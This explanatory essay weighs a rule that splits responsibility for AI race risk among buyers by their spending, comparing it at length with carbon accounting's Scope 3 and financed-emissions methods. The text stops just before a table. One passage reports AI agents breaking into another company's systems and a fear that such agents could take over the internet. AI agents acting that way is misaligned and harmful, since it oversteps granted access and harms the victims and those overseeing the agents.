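# Sharing responsibility for AI race risk by how much each buyer spends

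## The proposal and the kinds of responsibility it might measure

The spending-share rule divides responsibility for the dangers of competitive AI development among the people and organisations that pay for AI. A customer who supplies one per cent of the AI companies' revenue is responsible for one per cent of the risk that those companies create by racing each other. The idea comes from carbon accounting, in which a firm counts its suppliers' emissions (part of Scope 3) as well as its own, and often estimates its suppliers' emissions from the money it spent. The method is awkward to apply to AI because it is less clear how to divide a chance of disaster than a tonne of carbon dioxide, and because people mean several things by "responsibility". A percentage that suits one meaning may be useless for another.

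### The race and the risk

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models. Examples include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. A buyer is anyone who pays for a lab's models, directly or through a reseller.

People call AI development a race because each lab has reason to hurry even if all would rather go slowly. Friedman (2025), in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. The first company to market with a much better model may win an outsized share of customers and easier access to capital. A lab that moves money and computing power from improving its models to making them safe may therefore lose ground to rivals that do not. Since no lab can trust the others to hold back, each cuts corners. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts much of this, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*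 (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and so worsen the dangers of AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees on this point, despite thinking that Amodei already has too much power over the technology.

Writers use "catastrophic risk" to mean different things. In its most extreme sense, it is the chance that AI kills everyone or that humanity permanently loses control of it. Friedman sets a lower threshold, a disaster too expensive for the company that caused it to pay for, and uses as a benchmark the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the United States alone an estimated $16 trillion. Race risk is only the part of catastrophic risk that competition adds. If the chance of catastrophe is 5% with the labs racing and would have been 3% had they moved at a pace they all thought prudent, the race risk is two percentage points.

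Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the share prospectus it made public in October 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Nolan adds that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the work behind today's AI, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried about this "at all".

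Their disagreement is clearest over an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better behaved, could take over the internet. LeCun blames leaky, badly designed test enclosures and calls such incidents wholly preventable. They disagree about whether the problem lies in the models, and grows as they improve, or in careless engineering around them. LeCun's diagnosis leaves some room for smaller risks from an AI race, because hurried companies do careless engineering, but very little room for a risk of extinction.

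### From a payment to a riskier world

A subscription might increase the risk from an AI race by helping a lab build better models sooner. The lab can spend the money on computing power and research, or use its sales to attract investors. Rivals may then speed up to match the better models, leaving less time for safety work.

OpenAI advertises the early part of this chain as a strength. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its finance chief, Friar (2026), described a "flywheel" in which computing power produces better models, better models bring in customers, and customers' money buys more computing power. By Friar's figures, OpenAI's computing capacity was 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue went from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. The ratio stayed at roughly $10 billion of revenue per gigawatt,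 which appears to support treating dollars as a proxy for acceleration but doesn't show how much computing power one more dollar of sales pays for. Friar reads the causation largely the other way, and holds that more computing power would have brought in customers faster.

OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) lists private capital and commercial partnerships alongside product revenue as supports for growth, and includes revenue in the evidence the company uses to make investment decisions. A payment may therefore matter partly as a signal of demand. Anthropic looks more dependent on its customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion, which suggests that sales have covered most of its spending so far. In the forum thread *How should one feel morally about using chatbots*, however, Brendan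 Long argued that a subscription adds nothing, because a lab short of money would sell more stock.

The last step in the chain, from faster development to greater danger, depends more on judgement than on financial accounts. Amodei argues that AI now does a growing share of the work of building its successors, and that this could outpace anyone's ability to understand and control the result. He thinks that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Competition makes such a delay harder. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that having AI improve AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also concedes that a lab which is ahead accelerates the whole field. Someone who shares LeCun's view can accept every step about money and still deny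 that faster development leads to greater danger.

### The rule and its nearest relatives

In symbols the spending-share rule is short:

responsibility of buyer *i* = (spending of *i* ÷ total revenue) × race risk

In a toy example, all the labs together earn $100 million a year and the race risk is 2%. A bank pays them $60 million, a hospital group $30 million, and individual subscribers the remaining $10 million. The bank's responsibility is 60% of 2%, or 1.2 percentage points. The hospital group's is 0.6 points and the subscribers' is 0.2, so the three shares add up to the full 2%. One subscriber who pays $240 a year is responsible for a risk of about five in a hundred million.

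The toy world pools the labs, which hides a choice between calculating responsibility for all labs together and calculating it lab by lab. Suppose one lab earns $80 million and another earns $20 million, but the smaller one is so reckless that it accounts for half of the race risk. Each lab then accounts for one percentage point, so a dollar paid to the small lab carries four times as much risk as a dollar paid to the large one. The pooled formula treats the two dollars as equal. It matches a lab-by-lab calculation only if each lab's part of the risk is proportional to its revenue.

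Nobody seems to have explicitly proposed sharing responsibility for AI race risk by how much each buyer spends. The closest institutional scheme is Friedman's, which charges labs, never their customers. If one lab caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier labs would have to cover the rest in proportion to how risky each of them is. For example, if the damage were $1 trillion and the lab that caused it could pay $200 billion, the others would divide the remaining $800 billion. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness with a formula that includes computing power and revenue from AI products, much as the US agency that insures bank deposits sets the fees that banks pay. Revenue is one of several indicators of how dangerous a lab is, and the scheme aims to give labs a financial reason to watch each other.

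Individual customers have worried about their own part for longer. In *Is it a bad idea to pay for GPT-4?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a user feared that subscribing was "a perfect way to be a raindrop in a dangerous flood" and planned to match the $20 monthly fee with a $20 donation to MIRI, an AI safety research institute. A commenter in *Cancelling GPT subscription*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave similar advice. A buyer who offsets this way looks for a donation that would cancel the harm of one payment, and doesn't need to divide a total among all buyers. The Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism* also holds subscribers responsible for what their money supports, but it objects to OpenAI's politics and doesn't assign shares of responsibility.

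### Four things "responsible" can mean

The least demanding sense of responsibility is causal. If a clinic buys note-taking software, and the vendor pays a frontier lab for the model inside it without telling the clinic, the clinic's money has still helped to fund the race. The contribution is tiny, and saying that the clinic made it does not imply any criticism.

Blame requires more. Roughly, a blameworthy buyer knew or should have known what the money would do, had a reasonable alternative, and went ahead anyway. An example is an executive who believes the race may kill millions and could get the same work done with a modest model from a company outside the race, but signs a large prepaid contract with the most reckless lab on the market to get a discount. This executive might have spent exactly as much as the clinic.

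Owing compensation is different again, because people can owe it without having done wrong. Parents, for example, pay for a window their child broke. Under Friedman's scheme, a careful lab would help pay for a catastrophe that a careless rival caused.

Another kind of responsibility is the duty to help reduce the risk, which looks forward and depends largely on who is able to help. A government department that buys very little AI might still be able to demand independent safety tests before it signs any contract, and so could do more than many bigger spenders. The LessWrong user's plan merges two senses of responsibility by treating a causal contribution as the ground of a duty to donate, which may be right but needs an argument.

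These senses of responsibility also differ in whether there is a fixed total to divide. Compensation has one, since the victims go short unless someone pays every dollar they are owed. Blame has no such total, because two people who push a boulder onto a house may both be entirely to blame, and a third person joining in would not make the first two less guilty. A rule whose results must sum to 100% therefore suits compensation more naturally than blame.

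### The argument for the rule

Anyone who defends the spending-share rule needs something like these premises:

1. The race creates a determinable amount of risk.
2. Each dollar of revenue contributes equally to that risk.
3. Responsibility is proportional to contribution.
4. The buyers' shares add up to the whole.

Call the race risk *R* and the labs' total revenue *T*. If the *T* dollars contribute equally and together account for all of *R*, each dollar contributes *R*/*T*, and a buyer who spends *s* contributes *sR*/*T*. If responsibility is proportional to contribution, the buyer's responsibility is a constant multiple of *sR*/*T*. Requiring all buyers' shares to sum to *R* sets that constant to one.

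All four premises are open to dispute. Estimates of the risk run from LeCun's lack of worry to Amodei's 25%. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts that Friedman cites, the median estimate of the chance of an extinction-level event was 5%, and a tenth of respondents said 25% or more. Those figures concern AI as a whole, so the risk added by the race would need a separate estimate. Amodei also rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments choose to do. Such a risk can still be estimated at a given date, but a buyer's responsibility would then rise or fall with decisions the buyer had no part in.

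The premise that every dollar carries equal responsibility is harder to defend. Amodei argues that Anthropic, by setting an example on safety, can make the total risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist. If he is right, a payment to Anthropic might deserve a negative share of responsibility. He has an interest in that conclusion, but even if he is wrong, the premise fails as long as some labs are more careful than others.

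The clinic and the executive are a counterexample to proportionality if "responsibility" means blame. Proportionality is more plausible for causal contribution, where it is nearly true by definition.

The premise that buyers' shares add up to all of the race risk is a large moral claim. It leaves no responsibility for the executives who chose the pace, the investors or the chip makers, unless the same risk is counted twice. A defender could multiply each buyer's share by the fraction of the risk that belongs to buyers as a group, but revenue figures can't establish that fraction.

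### What a coherent measure has to do

A rough rule can still be coherent. Four tests seem fair, and a measure might pass them for one sense of responsibility but fail them for another.

If two situations differ only in how somebody keeps the accounts, the shares of responsibility should be the same. Advertising already makes this requirement hard to meet. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) explains that advertisers help to pay for OpenAI's free tier. A person who uses free ChatGPT all day has a spending share of zero. Whether the advertiser counts as a buyer depends on whether its payment is described as money for a model or money for an audience, but the description makes no difference to the race.

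The measure should divide up the whole risk, with no part assigned twice or left out. Even shares based on something irrelevant could meet this requirement, so the measure should also track something that matters morally, such as what a buyer caused, knew, gained or could have prevented. Spending has some connection with each of these, which makes the rule tempting, but the connection is looser for some than for others.

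Finally, the measure should help a buyer who wants to act better see which action would improve matters. A percentage of revenue is poorly suited to this. If every buyer cut its spending by half, the labs would lose half of their income, but every buyer's percentage would stay the same. Any improvement would have to appear in the other factor of the formula, the race risk itself, which buyers cannot determine from their invoices.

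## How carbon accounting assigns emissions to buyers

Companies around the world report their greenhouse gas emissions under the rules of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a partnership of businesses, governments and campaign groups. The World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development launched it in 1998. The spending-share rule is based on the Protocol's treatment of purchases but leaves out most of the warnings that come with it.

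### The three scopes

The GHG Protocol's *Corporate Value Chain (Scope 3) Accounting and Reporting Standard*, published in 2011, sorts emissions by who owns or controls their source. For a furniture maker, Scope 1 covers emissions from its own boilers and vans. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, from the mine that supplied the ore for its steel to the incinerator that burns its old desks. Companies that follow the Protocol's basic corporate standard must report Scopes 1 and 2, but Scope 3 is optional unless they also claim to follow the Scope 3 standard.

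Scope 3 has fifteen categories, which the GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* sets out in full. The first eight are upstream and concern mainly what a company buys. The other seven are downstream and concern what it sells, leases out or invests in. For the furniture maker they might include the following:

| Category | Example of a source of emissions |
|---|---|
| 1. Purchased goods and services | Making the steel and timber it buys |
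| 2. Capital goods | Making its saws and presses |
| 3. Fuel- and energy-related activities | Extracting the gas that its power supplier burns |
| 4. Upstream transportation and distribution | Trucking steel to its factory |
| 5. Waste generated in operations | Burying its offcuts in landfill |
| 6. Business travel | Flights to trade fairs |
| 7. Employee commuting | Workers' cars |
| 8. Upstream leased assets | Heating a warehouse it rents |
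| 9. Downstream transportation and distribution | Deliveries that a retailer pays for |
| 10. Processing of sold products | Another firm cutting its boards into shelves |
| 11. Use of sold products | Electricity for its motorised desks |
| 12. End-of-life treatment of sold products | Burning old desks |
| 13. Downstream leased assets | Heating a building it lets to a tenant |
| 14. Franchises | Lighting franchised showrooms |
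| 15. Investments | Factories of a company in which it holds shares |

A company that pays for an AI model would count the emissions from producing it in Scope 3 category 1 (purchased goods and services), while an investor in the lab that made the model would use category 15 (investments).

The Protocol also sets a boundary for each category. For purchased goods, a company must count all emissions produced between the extraction of raw materials and the goods' arrival. For business travel, it must count what the airline emits in running its planes, but the emissions from building them are optional. These limits keep the count from going on endlessly. Nobody has set any for race risk, so a buyer can't tell whether its share should include the risk that a lab's chip suppliers help to create.

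### Estimating the emissions behind a purchase

The Protocol's technical guidance of 2013 offers four methods for purchased goods and services. Suppose a firm spends $1 million on 2,000 desks.

With the supplier-specific method, the desk maker calculates the emissions for each desk and tells the buyer. If each desk accounts for 80 kilograms of CO2e, a purchase of 2,000 desks comes to 160 tonnes. (CO2e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.) With the hybrid method, the desk maker supplies the data it has, perhaps 40 tonnes from its own fuel and electricity, and the buyer estimates the rest from industry averages, perhaps 130 tonnes for the steel and timber, for a total of 170 tonnes. With the average-data method, the buyer needs no data from the supplier and multiplies the number or weight of the goods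 by an industry average, so at 90 kilograms a desk it would report 180 tonnes.

The spend-based method needs only the invoice. The buyer multiplies the money it spent by the average emissions per dollar for that kind of product. At 0.2 kilograms of CO2e per dollar:

$1,000,000 × 0.2 kg per dollar = 200,000 kg = 200 tonnes

The average usually comes from an environmentally extended input–output model, which combines statistics on what each industry buys from every other industry with statistics on each industry's emissions. The average covers a broad class of products across a whole economy, so it doesn't reflect the emissions of a particular supplier.

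The method's best-known flaw is that reported emissions rise with prices even when actual emissions don't. If the price of a desk doubles and the firm buys another 2,000 identical desks, it spends $2 million and reports 400 tonnes instead of 200. Accountants can adjust for general inflation, but that doesn't correct for a price change by one supplier. The method can also report higher emissions for a cleaner product, which is a worse problem for anyone hoping to reward good behaviour. If the desk maker switches to recycled steel, halves its emissions and raises its original price by 10%, the firm reports 220 tonnes for the same number of desks.

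The spending-share rule assigns race risk to buyers in the same way that one carbon accounting method assigns emissions. The GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026), a progress report on draft changes, explains that the existing standard lets a company obtain a supplier's total emissions figure and count a share of it equal to the company's share of the supplier's production. That share can be measured in physical units or, as in the spending-share rule, in money. If a desk maker accounts for 50,000 tonnes a year and has revenue of $200 million, a customer who pays it $1 million is assigned 0.5% of the emissions, or 250 tonnes.

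A general price rise doesn't change a customer's share of the emissions. If the desk maker doubles all its prices and sells the same goods, the customer pays $2 million out of $400 million, which is still 0.5%. But a customer who negotiates its bill down to $500,000 takes on only about 125 tonnes for the same desks, and the other customers take on the rest.

The calculation is also inaccurate when a supplier sells very different things. If the desk maker earns half its revenue from heavy steel shelving, someone who buys only light wooden desks is assigned some of the shelving's emissions. The GHG Protocol therefore proposes to forbid companies from calculating their emissions as a share of a supplier's company-wide total unless the supplier is "homogeneous", meaning that its emissions are fairly uniform across its operations. In the technical working group drafting the changes, 91% supported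 this. Google would fail this test as a supplier of AI, since it also sells advertising, phones and cloud storage.

The draft makes an exception for overheads, including research and development, whose emissions companies may spread over everything a supplier sells. A defender of the spending-share rule could similarly treat work on a lab's next model as an overhead and spread its risk over all of today's customers. That would answer the complaint that these customers are paying for a different product, but treating the work as an overhead would still be a bookkeeping choice.

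### The investor's share

Banks and investors have a parallel rule. The Partnership for Carbon Accounting Financials (PCAF), which sets emissions accounting standards for the finance industry, gives each of them a slice of the emissions of the companies they fund:

financed emissions = (amount invested ÷ company value) × company's emissions

Company value here means equity plus debt, so shareholders and lenders divide the company's emissions between them. A bank that has lent $50 million to a company valued at $1 billion counts 5% of the company's emissions as its own. If the company emits 200,000 tonnes a year, the bank reports 10,000 tonnes.

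This formula has a similar price problem. Suppose the company's share price rises until the company is worth $1.25 billion, while the loan stays at $50 million. The bank's share of the emissions falls to 4%, or 8,000 tonnes, and the formula assigns the difference to shareholders, even though the factories run as before.

The denominator matters just as much. Under the 2011 standard, a shareholder's share of emissions depends only on its share of the equity. If a company has $500 million of equity and $500 million of debt, a shareholder with $50 million of the equity is assigned 10% of the emissions. The draft revisions would add debt to the denominator, as PCAF does, which would cut the figure to 5%. The GHG Protocol wants this partly to ensure "equal-weighting of accountability between equity and debt holders". This may well be fairer, but it would halve the shareholder's reported emissions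 without the shareholder doing anything.

Carbon accounting can assign all of a company's emissions to its buyers and all of them again to its financiers. If every customer of a steelmaker counted its portion accurately, the portions would add up to 100% of the steelmaker's emissions, and so would the portions counted by its lenders and shareholders. Similarly, one formula could assign all of a frontier lab's race risk to its customers and another could assign all of it to its investors, and neither formula gives a reason to prefer it to the other.

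### One tonne in four inventories

This kind of overlap occurs throughout Scope 3. In the GHG Protocol's example, a power generator burns fuel to produce electricity for an appliance. The emissions are Scope 1 for the generator, Scope 2 for the appliance's user, and Scope 3 for both its manufacturer and its retailer. If the generator emits one tonne, that tonne appears in four inventories, which add up to four tonnes.

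The rules do prevent some double counting. A company may not count the same emission twice in its own inventory, and the definitions are meant to keep two companies from both reporting the same emission under Scope 1, or both under Scope 2. If every source had an owner who reported its emissions accurately, all Scope 1 figures would add up to the true total. Adding up Scope 3 figures would not give that total, and the Protocol tells users not to add them across companies to find a region's emissions.

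The GHG Protocol calls the overlap "a natural feature of a value chain" and defends it on the grounds that each party can reduce emissions in a way the others can't. The generator can switch to a cleaner fuel, the manufacturer can design a more efficient appliance, the retailer can stock it, and the user can run it less. If the rules assigned all the emissions to the generator, the other three would have none to reduce in their own accounts.

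The Protocol is stricter about double counting when money is involved. If a reduction in emissions earns a credit that can be sold, the companies should settle by contract who owns it, so that two of them don't sell the same reduction. Overlapping shares would also be a problem in climate lawsuits and levies, which attach money to emissions too. Double counting might therefore be acceptable if spending shares are only used to show buyers where to look, but not if they determine what buyers owe.

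### What the figures are for

According to the GHG Protocol, the main goal of a Scope 3 inventory is to help companies focus on their "greatest GHG reduction opportunities". For example, when the electricity and gas company National Grid compiled one, it found that customers' use of the energy it sold was by far its biggest source of Scope 3 emissions. National Grid had set out to become a low-carbon business, so this finding was useful even without an exact figure.

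In the Protocol's terms, a company has control over its direct emissions and influence over its indirect ones. When it decides which Scope 3 activities deserve most attention, it may consider its influence over them, along with their size, its exposure to risk and the concerns of outsiders. The engineering company Abengoa used its influence as a customer to require every supplier to set up a system for reporting the emissions behind what it sold to Abengoa. Abengoa's Scope 3 total doesn't measure how much of that influence it has.

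The Protocol also states that its figures are for tracking one company's emissions over time, and that the standard "is not designed to support comparisons between companies", because companies use different methods and data and differ in size and structure. The spending-share rule is designed to make such comparisons, since its only output is a ranking of buyers by responsibility.

The Protocol's stated aims do not include dividing moral responsibility. It lists "accountability" among the business goals that an inventory can serve, alongside reputation and public disclosure, but the word seems to mean being open about emissions and managing them. A company that reports a supplier's tonne accepts that the tonne belongs in its accounts without accepting blame for it. The overlaps also count against a moral reading, because four companies cannot each bear sole responsibility for one tonne,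 and the Protocol has no rule for dividing it among them.

The GHG Management Institute, a non-profit that trains carbon accountants, argues in its 2025 critique *What is GHG Accounting?* that allocating responsibility for emissions to individual companies is a "normative choice" with no technically correct answer. If so, anyone who uses carbon accounting's method to measure responsibility for AI risk has to supply the moral argument separately.

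### Counting each tonne once

Some economists have tried to remove the double counting. Gallego and Lenzen (2005), in *A consistent input–output formulation of shared producer and consumer responsibility*, point out that consumers have no reason to care what they buy if producers are responsible for all emissions, and that the reverse arrangement gives producers no reason to clean up. They propose that each firm keep responsibility for part of the emissions it causes or receives from its suppliers and pass the rest on to its customers. Final consumers get whatever is left, and the parts add up to the actual total.

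Under the seemingly fair rule that each firm keeps half the responsibility it receives and passes the rest to its buyers, the final buyers' share depends on how many firms are in the supply chain. Suppose a steel mill emits 100 tonnes in making steel for a parts maker, who sells parts to a desk maker, who sells desks to households. The mill keeps 50 tonnes, the parts maker 25 and the desk maker 12.5, which leaves 12.5 for the households. If the parts maker and the desk maker merge, the mill still keeps 50, the merged firm keeps 25, and the households get 25. The merger doubles the households' share without changing anything about the desks.

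Lenzen and colleagues (2007), in *Shared producer and consumer responsibility*, proposed a solution based on value added, which is the difference between what a firm sells and what it buys from other firms. Each firm keeps a fraction of the emissions equal to its value added divided by its sales. In the steel example, suppose the mill buys ore and fuel for $40,000 and sells steel for $100,000, the parts maker sells parts for $160,000, and the desk maker sells desks for $200,000. For simplicity, leave out any emissions apart from the mill's 100 tonnes:

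| | Bought | Sold | Fraction kept | Tonnes kept | Tonnes passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel mill | $40,000 | $100,000 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| Parts maker | $100,000 | $160,000 | 37.5% | 15 | 25 |
| Desk maker | $160,000 | $200,000 | 20% | 5 | 20 |
| Households | | | | 20 | |

If the parts maker and the desk maker merge, the new firm buys steel for $100,000 and sells desks for $200,000. It keeps half of the 40 tonnes it receives, the same 20 tonnes the two firms kept between them before, and the households still get 20. This result holds in general because each firm passes on a fraction of the emissions it receives equal to its purchases divided by its sales, and the intermediate prices cancel when these fractions are multiplied along the chain.

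This method improves on a bare spending share and leaves some responsibility with producers. Merely redrawing the accounts should not change anyone's share, and under this method it doesn't, at least for mergers. Applied to AI, the method would also give the fraction of race risk that belongs to buyers as a group, which cannot be calculated from revenue alone.

However, the figure might be odd. A lab that earned $10 billion and paid other companies $12 billion, mostly for computing power, would have negative value added. It would pass on 120% of the risk it received or caused, so its own share would be negative. Whole industries rarely have negative value added, but a young company that grows on investors' money easily could. One defence of value added is that it roughly tracks how much of the production process a firm controls, but it clearly doesn't for a lab in this position.

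There are other ways to divide a total without overlap, such as the Shapley value from game theory, but critics have objected to the requirement that shares sum to 100%.

### Why counting twice can help

Caro and colleagues (2013), in *Double counting in supply chain carbon footprinting*, argue that if an account is meant to make firms reduce emissions, the shares of emissions assigned to them may need to add up to more than total emissions. This is because several firms can often reduce the same emissions by different means.

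Suppose a desk maker and its customer both influence a process that emits 100 tonnes, each tonne does $100 of damage, and the government charges firms $100 for every tonne assigned to them. The customer could cut emissions by 10 tonnes by simplifying its order, which would cost it $700. Society would avoid $1,000 of damage, so the change is worth making. But if the rules assign half of the emissions to each firm, the customer saves only $500 in charges and doesn't make the change. If the customer is charged for all 100 tonnes, it saves $1,000 and simplifies its order.

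The same reasoning applies if the desk maker also has a $700 improvement available. To get both improvements, the government has to assign 100 tonnes to each firm, or 200 tonnes in all. This over-allocation is needed even when the charge per tonne equals the true damage. Caro and colleagues reach the same conclusion for an arrangement in which one leading company voluntarily offsets the entire supply chain's emissions and then recovers the cost from the other firms by contract.

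The firms in the example pay for twice the damage they do, which would be unjust as compensation. A government could refund a fixed sum to each firm without weakening its incentive to cut emissions, because the refund would not depend on how much the firm emits. A rule whose shares must sum to 100% suits compensation but can weaken incentives. A small buyer of AI that received credit for only 1% of an improvement would have little reason to press a lab for safety tests, even if it was well placed to win them.

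### What a company is linked to and what its decisions change

Carbon accountants distinguish attributional accounts from consequential ones. An attributional account adds up the emissions that a boundary rule assigns to a company or product. A consequential account estimates how a particular decision would change total emissions. Scope 3 inventories are attributional, although the GHG Protocol makes this less clear by defining indirect emissions as "a consequence of the activities of the reporting company". The spend-based method does not estimate what would have happened if the company had not made the purchase.

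The two kinds of account can support opposite decisions. If a car maker switches from aluminium smelted with coal power to aluminium smelted with hydropower, its Scope 3 emissions fall sharply. But if the hydropowered smelter was already selling all it could make, some other customer now has to buy the coal-powered metal. That customer's Scope 3 emissions rise and total emissions stay the same, so a consequential account would put the effect of the switch at about zero.

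Matthew Brander, who studies carbon accounting at the University of Edinburgh, argues for keeping attributional inventories separate from consequential estimates. In *The most important GHG accounting concept you may not have heard of* (2022), he writes that attributional inventories are useful for tasks such as tracking emissions against a target, but that relying on them to choose between actions can raise total emissions. An inventory covers only emissions inside its boundary, and a decision may have its main effects outside it. Decisions therefore need a consequential estimate as well.

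Consequential accounts have weaknesses too. They need a baseline, which is a claim about what would otherwise have happened. Nobody can observe that, and a company can choose a baseline that makes it look good. The reductions that companies report also may not sum to the actual reduction. If a coal plant closes only because two large customers leave together, each can truthfully say that the plant would have stayed open without its own decision, and each can claim the whole reduction.

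A spending share is an attributional figure. It assigns a buyer part of a lab's race risk but doesn't estimate how much the risk would fall if the buyer cancelled. The bank's 1.2 percentage points in the opening worked example therefore don't measure how much risk the bank could remove by ending its contract.

### Complaints, defences and the revision

The GHG Protocol's *Detailed Summary of Scope 3 Stakeholder Survey Responses* (2024) covers the views of about 350 people and organisations on Scope 3, which has been in use for about a decade and a half. Many called the spend-based method unreliable and wanted the Protocol to limit its use or explain when it is safe to use. Many also warned that too many companies depend on it and similar shortcuts because they can't get data from their suppliers. Small firms lack the money and staff to collect the data, and large firms have supply chains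 too complex to trace.

The method's best defence comes from the same survey, in which some respondents objected that many companies could not comply with the standard at all in the short term without it. A crude estimate of every purchase may be more useful than precise figures for the few suppliers who respond, especially to a company that has never looked at its supply chain. Most respondents were at least somewhat satisfied with the standard and wanted minor changes. But they chose to answer a survey by the standard's publisher, so they may not represent companies that gave up on Scope 3 or never tried it.

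The GHG Management Institute is more critical, arguing that Scope 3 totals change from year to year mainly with how much a company spends or sells. A company that works with its suppliers to cut emissions sees little change in its total, and can show a large reduction only by doing less business. Many companies then buy carbon credits to meet their targets, and critics accuse them of greenwashing. The Institute compares the system to a school that holds each student accountable for the grades of all the others. It would prefer a system closer to a small group project, in which a company is responsible for a short list of physical sources that it can identify and act on.

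The Institute argues that organisations change their behaviour more when accountability is exclusive, which seems to contradict Caro and colleagues, who want more than one firm to answer for the same tonne. The Institute cites research on shared resources, including the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's studies of communities that managed fisheries, forests and irrigation, so the evidence bears only indirectly on company accounts. Much of the conflict disappears when we consider how well emissions are measured. Over-allocation works in Caro's model because a firm that cuts 10 tonnes reports 10 tonnes less. Under the spend-based method, the same cut doesn't change the firm's reported figure, so the firm has no more incentive to act when it answers for 100% of that figure than when it answers for 50%.

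The Institute proposes replacing the single inventory with four separate statements: a narrow inventory of identified physical sources, a consequential estimate of what the company's climate projects achieve, indicators of technological change such as the share of electric vehicles in a car maker's output, and a rough analysis of the whole value chain. Spend-based figures would remain only in the value chain analysis. Companies would use them to find areas worth investigating and update them only after major changes to their suppliers or products.

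The Protocol's draft changes keep the spend-based method but would require companies to report spend-based emissions separately from those they calculate from better data, a change that 80% of the working group supported. One version of the draft leaves a large loophole, because a company that is "unable or unwilling" to sort its emissions could label all of them "unclassified". Companies would also have to cover at least 95% of their required Scope 3 emissions. The GHG Management Institute criticizes such thresholds because a company cannot know whether it has covered 95% of a total that nobody can determine precisely.

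None of this is in force at the end of 2026. The GHG Protocol (2026) announced in July that it would merge its corporate standards with the corporate standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and the GHG Protocol's *Consolidated Standard Development Plan* (2026) replaced the separate plan for revising Scope 3. The new plan schedules public consultation on the combined draft for the second quarter of 2027 and publication for the last quarter of 2028. Until then, companies continue to use the 2011 standard.

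The planned structure moves some way towards the position of Brander and the Institute. Companies would report their physical emissions separately from those they claim through contracts, such as certificates for renewable electricity, and would report the effects of their actions in a further statement. The GHG Protocol already advises companies that want to start early to keep these figures apart and not to subtract one from another. An AI buyer that followed the same advice would report its share of spending separately from its best estimate of what its decisions had changed.

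## Working out a buyer's share of a frontier lab

Suppose a software company paid Anthropic $10 million in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's revenue for those six months was $16,286 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, so the company's spending share was:

$10 million ÷ $16,286 million = 0.061%

The software company is a large customer, since only about 250 customers brought Anthropic $10 million or more in the year to September 2026. If Anthropic accounted for one percentage point of the race risk, the software company would be responsible for about six chances in a million.

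Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it applied to list its shares on the stock market, so the division is easy. But the result depends on what counts as revenue, who counts as the buyer and which months are included. Other defensible choices give the same company a share as low as 0.009%.

### Gross or net revenue

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic's models to their cloud customers and keep a cut. A lab can book the customer's whole payment as revenue and the cut as an expense (the gross method), or it can book only what it receives (the net method). Anthropic uses the gross method, while OpenAI uses the net method for certain partner sales, as Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 and the cloud company keeps $16, the lab's revenue is $100 under the gross method and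 $84 under the net method.

Both labs comply with US accounting rules, under which the right method depends on the lab's role in the sale. Anthropic regards itself as the "principal" because it sets the price and delivers the service, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting on the draft prospectus. OpenAI has told investors that this treatment inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars.

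OpenAI's annualised revenue in autumn 2026 was $50 billion by its own method and $70 billion by an estimate meant to match Anthropic's method. A customer who pays OpenAI $100 million a year directly therefore accounts for 0.20% or 0.14% of its revenue, depending on the method.

A calculation that subtracts cloud companies' fees from a lab's revenue must also subtract them from each buyer's spending. In 2025, customers bought $2.16 billion of Anthropic's services through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and Amazon and Google kept about $351 million of that, or 16 cents per dollar. Subtracting those fees lowers Anthropic's 2025 revenue from $4,585 million to $4,234 million. The share of a customer who paid Anthropic $10 million directly rises from 0.22% to 0.24%. If a customer paid the same amount through a cloud company, only about $8.4 million reached Anthropic, so its share falls to 0.20%.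 Dividing everything customers paid by net revenue would make the shares add up to 108%.

The net method suits the spending-share rule better, because the amount a lab receives doesn't depend on how it books the fee. Mixing the two methods distorts comparisons between labs. On the 2025 figures, switching from gross to net raises a direct customer's share by 8% at Anthropic but by 40% at OpenAI. Using each lab's headline revenue would make OpenAI's customers look more responsible than Anthropic's for the same payment.

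### Customers and investors

Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. Revenue covered 36% of them and investors' money had to cover the rest, so a $10 million payment from a customer was 0.22% of revenue but only 0.08% of spending. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, so its customers covered a similar share, 38%.

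Dividing by expenses provides something that revenue alone can't, which is a figure for the fraction of the risk that belongs to buyers as a group. Unfortunately the fraction is very unstable. Anthropic's quarterly revenue and operating results for 2026 give the following:

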